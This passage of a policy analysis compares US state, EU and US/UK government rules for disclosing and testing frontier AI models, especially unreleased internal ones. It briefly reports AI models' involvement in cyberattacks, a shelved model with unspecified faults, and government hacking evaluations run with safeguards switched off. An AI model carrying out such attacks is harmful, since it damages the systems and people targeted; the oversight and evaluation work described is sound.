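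The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. These conditions don't remove the "soft pressure" that Rif Saurous of METR described to California's senators, since the developer can hire a different auditor the next year.

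The auditor may see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published under the law. The company can make the auditor read them on company premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The law doesn't mention access to the models, so it is unclear whether an auditor could insist on running its own tests.

The audit covers internal use. It tests compliance with the section on frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026), which includes the framework's provisions on internal use, the duty to send the state internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor can therefore check whether a company sent its summaries and, if the auditor obtains the full assessments, whether the summaries were accurate. This partly addresses the complaint that nobody can check such documents in California. The audit doesn't cover the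 duty to report incidents, which is in another section.

The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. Officials also get the redacted copy and can ask for access to the report itself, but the company may still withhold trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, so officials may see little more than the public does.

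These requirements don't produce capability figures that can be compared across companies, because the auditor measures each company against its own framework. Suppose one company promises extra safeguards once a model passes half of its private hacking tests, and another promises them once a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software. Both companies pass the audit if they keep their promises, but readers still don't know which has the more capable model, or how far either company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. The auditor may have seen the test scores, but the audit report doesn't have to include them.

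A failed audit might be more informative. If a company started using a model widely in March but didn't review its safeguards until May, the auditor would have to describe any material deviation from the company's framework. Unless the company redacted that passage, forecasters might learn that the model existed and when employees began to use it, but they would get such dates only from companies that had broken their own rules.

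Internal models may also change too fast for an annual audit. Kwon and Casper note that companies can keep fine-tuning these models and connecting them to other systems without producing the distinct versions that customers expect. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between annual audits.

Illinois also requires developers to provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which would make the results easier for public trackers to collect. The summaries would still cover only deployed models, and each company would choose its own tests.

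### The three laws compared

John Bailey compares the three states in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The table lists the three statutes' disclosure provisions.

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of large developers | None | Public, from 2027 | Public, from 2027 |
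| Framework | Public | Public, from 2027 | Public, from 2028 |
| Transparency report | Public, by deployment | Public, by deployment | Public, by deployment; machine-readable risk summaries |
| Internal-use summary | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential |
| Incident report | Confidential, within 15 days | Confidential, within 72 hours | Confidential, within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028; summary and redacted report public |
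| State's annual report | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 |

Bailey's argument supports disclosure in general, but the documents most likely to contain facts about internal models are confidential or can be redacted. The differences between the states matter less to forecasters than to companies, because anyone can read what a company publishes for Illinois. California may also add audits. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Newsom's November proposals include mandatory third-party oversight.

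### GPT-6.1 Astra under both laws

If both laws had been fully in force in September 2026, including the Illinois audits, OpenAI would already have been on both public lists because of its earlier models. Its entries wouldn't have changed when OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra or when it shelved the model. The company would have owed neither state a transparency report unless it had deployed the model.

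Officials might have known more, because OpenAI would also have owed Illinois any internal-use summary it owed California. It would have owed New York one only if it had developed or operated the model at least partly in that state, and whether it did is not publicly known. The 72-hour deadline probably wouldn't have applied, since nothing public shows that the model's faults amounted to a critical safety incident.

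The public would have been most likely to learn something from the Illinois audit. An auditor could have checked whether OpenAI followed its framework when it considered releasing the model and decided how widely staff could use it. If the audit had covered 2026 and finished at the end of March 2027, OpenAI would have had to publish the redacted report by the end of April, seven months after the Wall Street Journal's story. But if OpenAI had followed its procedures, the auditor might have had no reason to mention Astra.

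### Federal preemption

By early December 2026, no federal statute had preempted (overridden) the three state laws, but both the White House and members of Congress had tried to limit state regulation of AI.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

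Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. His group makes the same objection to a policy statement the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July, under which federal regulation would implicitly override conflicting state AI laws. The courts have not settled the question, and Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports.

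The White House can also discourage states from passing laws. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. In February, a White House office called the bill "unfixable" in a letter to the state senate's majority leader. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

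The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would stop states from adding substantive duties for AI developers on incident reporting, outside audits and openness about risk, the main subjects of the state laws. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it would also set national requirements in these areas, including model cards (documents that describe a model).

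On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would let states keep laws "more protective" than the federal one. She hasn't released the full text. It is unclear whether a requirement to publish, for example, the date a model was first used internally would count as protective, since it would mainly inform people.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January. That probably improves the revised version's prospects. The industry still wants one national standard. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA argued for a "harmonized national approach", while Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

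Even a federal law that didn't preempt the state laws could reduce what companies publish. Illinois lets developers comply with its act by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. The standard must match Illinois' rules on incident reporting and audits, but the conditions don't cover transparency reports or the public list of developers. New York allows this substitution only for incident reports, which the public can't read.

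## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Under the three state laws, a company must publish facts about a particular model only when it deploys that model. The European Union's rules can apply earlier, and they cover more of what forecasters want to know, including training compute and a model's role in building other models. But most of this information goes to one office in Brussels, which must keep it confidential.

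The EU AI Act is a 2024 regulation on many kinds of AI. According to a question-and-answer page from the European Commission, the EU's executive, the Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 to any company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, wherever it is based. The heaviest duties concern models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold.

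The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that don't sign must show the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, that they comply in some other way. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter expected it to concern 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years.

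### Who receives what

| Information | Recipient | Basis | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training content | Public | Act | When the model goes on the market |
| List of models with systemic risk | Public | Act | No fixed date |
| Summaries of the framework and Model Report | Public | Code | Only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks |
| Notification of a model over 10^25 FLOP | Commission | Act | Within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of knowing that the model will pass it |
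| Safety and security framework | AI Office | Code | Within five business days of the company's final approval |
| Model Report | AI Office | Code | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Serious incident report | AI Office, and national authorities where relevant | Act and code | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Model Documentation Form | AI Office | Act and code | On request |

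Every provider must publish a summary of the content it used to train a model, using a template from the AI Office. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes both the template and the code of practice. The summary mainly helps copyright holders find out whether a company used their work. Even if it gave the exact amount of data, a forecaster would still need the number of parameters and the number of passes over the data to calculate training compute.

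The list of models with systemic risk could be more useful. Article 52 of the Act requires the Commission to publish it and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. If the Commission added each model as soon as its developer gave notice, outsiders could learn that a model existed while it was still in training. A company would probably object that its unannounced models are confidential, and the article's wording partly supports that objection.

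Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been fully assessed. The summaries need only describe risks and safeguards at a high level and don't have to include any scores.

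The code may help the public more through outside testing. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions they have on the market, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Except in unusual cases, a company can't delay publication of an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days. This could improve the data on released models, but the duty doesn't cover internal models.

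Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. They must protect trade secrets and source code in particular, as well as security interests and the conduct of investigations. The article sets no date for making the information public, so a company's training compute could remain secret long after it stopped mattering to competitors.

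### Facts that trackers now estimate

The Model Documentation Form would save Epoch AI a good deal of work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form covers a model's name, version, release date, architecture, size, training method and datasets, as well as the compute and energy used to train the model and serve it to users.

Epoch AI can often only estimate training compute, but the developer can calculate it from its own records. Epoch's interval for Grok 4 may extend a factor of about 31 above and below its estimate. The form would also allow checks on the developer's figure, since model size and the amount of data give an operation count, and energy use roughly indicates how much hardware was running.

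Trackers don't get the form because signatories only have to keep it on file for at least ten years after the model's release and give it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office may not have the figures for a given model either. Companies that build products on the model can ask for the parts of the form intended for them and usually receive them within 14 days, but the developer can apparently withhold trade secrets. The code encourages signatories to publish the documentation but doesn't require it.

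Companies have a commercial reason to withhold this information, because anyone who knew a model's training compute and benchmark scores could work out how efficiently the company trains its models. That is a fair argument for secrecy while a model is new, but a weaker one once the company has replaced it. Neither the code nor Article 78 distinguishes between new and replaced models.

### What a Model Report contains

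A Model Report contains much more information about capability than the state laws require companies to disclose. It must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and explain how the company ran and scored the tests and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human performance. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official with Model Reports from several companies could compare their models better than an outsider can, though the companies still choose many of the tests.

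Measure 7.1 of the code covers how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". If a model wrote training code for its successor, produced data for it or graded its answers, the report should describe that work. The code's glossary defines "use" to include use by the company itself, so use by employees counts. This is closer to what forecasters want to know about AI research automation than anything in California's internal-use summaries, which only have to summarise assessments of catastrophic risk.

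However, the measure requires a description and sets no unit. One company could report that the model wrote 80 per cent of its code, while another could report the number of experiments that the model ran without help. Neither figure would show how much faster research had become. But the code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk that companies must consider, so the test results in a Model Report may give officials some idea of that ability.

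In its Model Report, a company must also describe the techniques it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months, including the use of other AI models, and how more advanced models may differ from current ones. The report should include information that officials need to understand material changes in risk, such as a scaling law (a regular relationship between resources and performance) that suggests a new way to improve capabilities.

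A company's framework must also contain forecasts. For each risk whose severity levels it has defined by capability, the company estimates when it will have a model above the highest level that any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. The AI Office should therefore hold forecasts from the people with the best information about internal models. Companies can leave these estimates out of the public summary if they count as sensitive commercial information. The code also notes that statements about future plans may change.

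A company must update the Model Report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed or if a more capable model will go on the market within a month.

### Before a model goes on the market

The Commission can learn of a model before training ends. According to the Act's Recital 112 (recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law), companies allocate computing power in advance, so they can tell beforehand whether a model will pass the threshold. Once a company can tell that a model will pass, it must notify the Commission within two weeks and include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. None of the state laws requires such an early report on an individual model.

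A signatory then has four weeks to approve its framework, and must do so at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The AI Office gets the unredacted framework and reports of any serious incidents, and can ask for more documents. During this time the signatory has to run lighter tests at points it has chosen, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute or when more people get access, but it doesn't have to send in the results as they arrive.

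The capability results and the description of how the company has used the model come with the Model Report, which may arrive on the day of release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim report must explain why the company accepts the risks, but it can omit the Measure 7.1 description of the model and its uses.

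OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to the system card cited in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). Under the code, the AI Office could have known that such a model existed for most of that time, but received the evaluation results only at the end.

### Does the Act cover internal models?

All this assumes that the company intends to place the model on the EU market. Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether the same rules apply to a model that a company only uses internally. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this an open question.

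The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a working product such as a coding agent with access to files and tools. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model or an AI system on the EU market, and to companies that put an AI system into service. Placing on the market means supplying a model or system in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".

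The argument for covering internal models starts with the AI system built on the model. For example, an American company might give its engineers in Dublin a coding agent that runs on an unreleased model with systemic risk.

1. The company has supplied an AI system for its own use in the EU, so it has put the system into service.
2. Under Recital 97, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.
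3. The recital exempts a model used for purely internal processes, if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports the last step, since it lists the absence of systemic risk as a condition of the internal-use exemption. Kwon and Casper conclude that this route would cover most internal models in operational use, because companies usually have to connect a model to tools and data before employees can do much with it.

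A company might claim a research exemption. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that the exemption wouldn't cover a model that speeds up work on the next commercial product. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or a system goes into service. Pistillo takes this to mean work done before any deployment, whether internal or external.

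There are good reasons to doubt that the Act covers models used only internally. Article 2(1)(a) uses "putting into service" only for AI systems, so a company could argue that using a general-purpose model internally doesn't bring the model under the Act, as Apollo Research acknowledges in its summary of Pistillo's work. The text linking systems to models is in a recital, and recitals help courts interpret EU law but aren't binding on their own. Recital 97 also excludes models used before market placement solely for research, development and prototyping. It is hard to separate development from use when an agent runs experiments for its own successor.

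If the engineers were in San Francisco instead of Dublin, though, the company wouldn't be using the system "in the Union". Pistillo examines two other ways the Act might still apply, one covering organisations in the EU that use AI systems and the other covering systems whose output is used there. Both concern systems, so neither resolves the doubt about models.

The wording of Article 2(1)(a) favours the companies, although the Act's concern with systemic risk is a reason to cover internal models. If an internal model counts as placed on the market when employees in the EU start to use it, the Model Report would seem to be due then, possibly months before release. Kwon and Casper nevertheless expect regulators to receive mainly frameworks and incident reports for purely internal models, because the code ties the Model Report to market placement. If they are right, the AI Office would learn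 about a company's procedures and incidents but not about the capabilities of its best model.

### Who has signed and what is public

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that had signed the whole code by September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI (called SpaceXAI in Epoch AI's estimates of computing power) signed only the safety chapter. Meta hasn't signed, according to a July report, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

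Of the five American developers in those estimates, three have accepted every chapter. xAI has promised Model Reports but not the documentation form, though the Act still requires it to document its models. Meta must also comply with the Act, but it hasn't committed to the Model Report or Measure 7.1. Even the AI Office may therefore lack comparable descriptions of how the five companies use AI in their research.

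Not every company has published its training summaries. In August the AI Office sent information requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some models may legitimately lack a summary, since companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

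Companies also publish documents that resemble the public summaries of Model Reports. Pistillo cites, for example, a system card for Claude Opus 4.5 and a separate safety framework report for Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic and Google would probably have published similar documents without the code. A reader can't tell from a system card alone how much of it was included because of the EU, California or the company's own policy.

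By early December 2026, the Commission was not known to have released its list of models with systemic risk. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission would not discuss which versions of the models were available in the EU.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. A fine can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which would be its most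 direct way to learn about their capabilities. But a company that never intends to release a model could dispute that power on the grounds already described.

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests later in August. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler, who wrote the latter, is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he is more likely to have seen the letters. The Office also asked companies with systemic-risk models about their safety duties, including security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. None of these subjects directly covers how far internal models are ahead of released ones, although the answers may touch on it.

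It isn't entirely clear how binding the requests were. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a "simple" request about an AI system but risks a fine for a misleading answer. Mondaq doesn't make the same distinction for general-purpose models, for which Article 91 empowers the Commission to require documents.

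At first the Commission didn't name the recipients. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that the Commission was seeking information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks by their models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said industry warnings about extreme dangers might be partly marketing, but that a company shouldn't release a system it considers very dangerous.

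The requests followed criticism of how the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post.

The code has a clearer category for this kind of event than California's law. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks, within five days of learning of their model's involvement. The duty applies throughout a model's life, so Kwon and Casper expect it to cover models a company never releases. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. If it had only just found out, it could have made that announcement before reporting to EU regulators and still met the deadline.

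An incident report could give the AI Office useful information about an internal model. It identifies the model and gives the dates and the chain of events. The final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, adds an analysis of the causes. Article 78 covers these reports, so anything in them that the company hasn't already published is likely to stay confidential.

The AI Office can now also get information from people inside the companies. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous reporting tool for engineers, contractors and others who work with model providers. Officials can ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. If an employee reported an internal model that the company hadn't mentioned, the office could then ask the company about it. Kwon and Casper point out that a regulator can't request documents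 about a model it doesn't know exists, and the tool partly addresses this problem.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". As of early December, it wasn't publicly known to have done any of these, or to have fined a provider of a general-purpose model. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an advocacy group, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. So far the public has learned which subjects the AI Office asked about, but not what the companies replied.

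### GPT-6.1 Astra under the EU rules

OpenAI has signed the whole code, and GPT-6.1 Astra almost certainly took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. If OpenAI meant the October release to include the EU, it probably had to notify the Commission, possibly before it finished training the model. In that case EU officials would have known about the model well before the Wall Street Journal's story of 28 September, though no public document shows that they did.

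OpenAI might not have owed a separate notification for GPT-6.1 Astra, because the code allows for many versions of the same model and OpenAI could have treated it as a new version of GPT-6 Astra. In that case, if OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra on the EU market, its Model Report on that model would have to describe any new version that OpenAI intended to release or that employees were using. Even if GPT-6.1 Astra counted as a new model, the report on its predecessor should have included some information about how more advanced models might differ.

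A Model Report on GPT-6.1 Astra would have been due by the model's release date, but OpenAI never released it. The report would have covered the faults that led OpenAI to shelve the model, because companies must describe a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. OpenAI may still have to produce the report if employees use the model in the EU and the broad reading of Recital 97 is correct. The argument is much weaker if employees use it only in the United States.

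The AI Office could ask OpenAI about the model, now that its name is public. But Article 78's confidentiality rules would apply to the answer, so outside forecasters probably wouldn't see it.

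## Federal reporting and government testing in the US and UK

Starting in 2023, American companies had to tell the federal government about their largest training runs, including planned ones. President Trump ended that requirement in January 2025. Since then, American and British officials have learned about unreleased models mainly by testing them with the developer's consent.

| Arrangement | Start | Trigger | What officials get | Duty to publish |
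|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Training a very large model, or planning to | Training plans, security measures, test results | None; the law restricted publication |
| US testing agreements | August 2024 | Voluntary | Access to models before and after release | None known |
| UK testing | 2023 | Voluntary | Access to models | None known; officials publish some results |
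| Executive order of June 2026 | June 2026 | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release | Access to the most advanced models | None |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary, during training and deployment | Nothing specified | None |

### The reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, directing the Commerce Department to collect reports on "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. His authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from companies to check whether American industry can meet the country's defence needs. The government reasoned that arms manufacturers would build these models into their products, so officials needed to know who was developing them and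 how reliable and secure they were.

The Commerce Department sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). A company would have to notify the department every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. Owners of computing clusters would have to do the same if a cluster could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and its machines had fast enough connections. A cluster of that size could reach 10^26 operations in about a month, so the two thresholds cover roughly the same companies.

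A company planning to start a training run in September would have to include it in its 15 April notice, which would list everything the company planned up to 15 October. Officials would therefore learn of the model about five months before training began. They would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would have to cover the company's training activities, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities. These would include tests of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities and to replicate itself.

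The reporting duty applied when a company trained a model, so the notices would have included models it later shelved or kept for its own staff. The later state laws kept the 10^26 threshold but tied the public report to deployment.

Officials would also have learned the location and total computing power of each large cluster, which Epoch AI can only estimate. They wouldn't necessarily have learned when employees first used a model or how much AI research the company had automated, but the department could have asked about both because the list of questions was a minimum.

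Forecasters would have seen none of this information, because the Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing it unless the president decides that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. The Commerce Department itself used outside data, citing Epoch AI's public tracking when it wrote that its threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies would have to report.

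Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized the rule. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* notes that he signed an order with a similar aim seventeen months later. Participation under the new order is voluntary.

### The agreements with CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the main federal body that tests unreleased models. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It has no permanent basis in law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

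According to MeriTalk, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the centre in August 2024, and it has since renegotiated both to suit the new administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware describes these five companies as all the major American laboratories, although Meta isn't among them.

The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so evaluators can measure what a model can do even if the public version would refuse. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified environments.

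Much about the terms remains unknown. CAISI didn't say in its announcement how long before release a company has to provide a model, whether the company has to provide models intended only for its own staff, or whether it can stop CAISI from publishing a result.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, "including on state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased". It had therefore tested more than one unreleased model, but it gave no names or scores and did not say how many evaluations it had published. Most are probably unpublished, since the known reports cover only a handful of models. In late 2024, under its old name, the centre and its British counterpart jointly published results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and its later reports include several on Chinese models.

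By the afternoon of 11 May, even the announcement's page on the Commerce Department's website returned an error, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had told CAISI to take it down. The Journal's story also ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

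In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out Trump's new executive order. CAISI kept testing models for the government. Analysts told the Journal that CAISI would probably share less with the public if security agencies gained more control over evaluation.

### The UK's published results

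The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has been more open about individual American models. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's computer network. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines in four sections of the network, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

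In 2026 the institute ran this test on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from wide release because of its hacking ability. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 11 to 60 per cent for the earlier version and about 31 to 83 per cent for the later one, so the apparent improvement could be due to chance.

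Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. The institute published its first results about a week later, while METR didn't add an early version of the model to its chart until May. If time horizons double every four months, they grow only about 4 per cent in a week, so the institute's delay would matter little to a forecaster. But Anthropic chose the announcement date, and its own disclosures show that it had the model before then. To work out how far ahead Anthropic was internally, a forecaster would have to count from the date employees began to use the model.

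The test also goes beyond 16 hours, the limit up to which METR considers its own measurements reliable. If Mythos Preview really completes a 20-hour task 6 times in 10, its 50% time horizon for that kind of work could be 20 hours or more. Putting that estimate on METR's chart would be rash, though, because METR bases its figures on many tasks and this is only one. The simulated network also has no defenders trying to stop the attack.

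### Chinese models by name, American models by average

On 23 July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). CAISI's publication freeze had therefore either ended by then or allowed exceptions.

The institutes ran "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark built on 41 vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. At its highest level the attacker can run any code on the target. The Decoder gives these results:

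| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks solved at the highest level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| "The Last Ones", average steps completed | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes named the Chinese models but not the American ones. A forecaster can compare the countries but can't match the 76.2 per cent to a company or a release date, and fitting a trend requires both. The institutes also switched off the safeguards around the closed American models to measure their full ability, so the test conditions differed from what customers get.

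In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI also estimates that the Chinese open-weight model is about eight months behind the frontier. UK AISI estimates that leading Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The estimates may differ because the institutes used different tests.

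CAISI's chart of the DeepSeek results covers publicly released models, and UK AISI likewise measures the gap from the release dates of closed models. If DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the best released American model, and the best internal American model was another four months ahead, the full gap would be twelve months. CAISI may have the test results to estimate that internal lead, but its published comparison doesn't include it.

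CAISI rates the hacking ability of American and Chinese models since early 2025 on an Elo scale, which gives forecasters a more continuous record. A 400-point rise multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91 per cent. Both countries' trend lines are rising, and the Chinese line has stayed below the American one. The record could show whether the pace of progress is changing, but only in hacking.

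### Why the American results stay private

CAISI doesn't need permission to test a model that anyone can download. Publishing the results doesn't reveal a product the developer has kept secret, and can warn businesses considering the model. For example, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports security weaknesses that could affect developers who build on DeepSeek's models.

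The results may also suit American policy. In the same evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek was behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, and one purpose of CAISI's agreements is to give the government a clear picture of international competition in AI. An office under political direction could be quicker to publish when American companies are ahead, even if its scores are right. The published evaluations may therefore not give forecasters a fair sample.

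An American company has more to lose if CAISI publishes a result for its unreleased model, because rivals would learn what it was about to sell and how good it was. If CAISI published against the company's wishes, the company could also stop cooperating, since nothing obliges it to provide the model. CAISI might then lose access to the models it most needs to test.

The security concerns about California's confidential summaries apply here too. A detailed report could also help a foreign government decide which laboratory to steal from. If the test uses classified information about weapons, even a list of its questions could be dangerous.

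As in California, these concerns are less convincing as reasons to withhold a score, especially a success rate on a named model that is already public. UK AISI published such a rate for Mythos Preview, one of the models whose hacking ability most worried American officials. CAISI could also delay a result until the model's release, when most of the risk of commercial harm has passed. Forecasters would still prefer a late score to none.

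### The secret testing framework

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a similar one because he feared it would slow American companies down (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). He asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models before release. He cut the access period from 90 days in earlier drafts to 30, and certain operators of critical infrastructure would also get access (Washington Technology, 2026, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*).

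Under the 30-day limit, a government would miss the first three months of internal use if a company used a model for four months before releasing it. The request also depends on a planned release, so it may not cover a model that the company meant to keep for itself.

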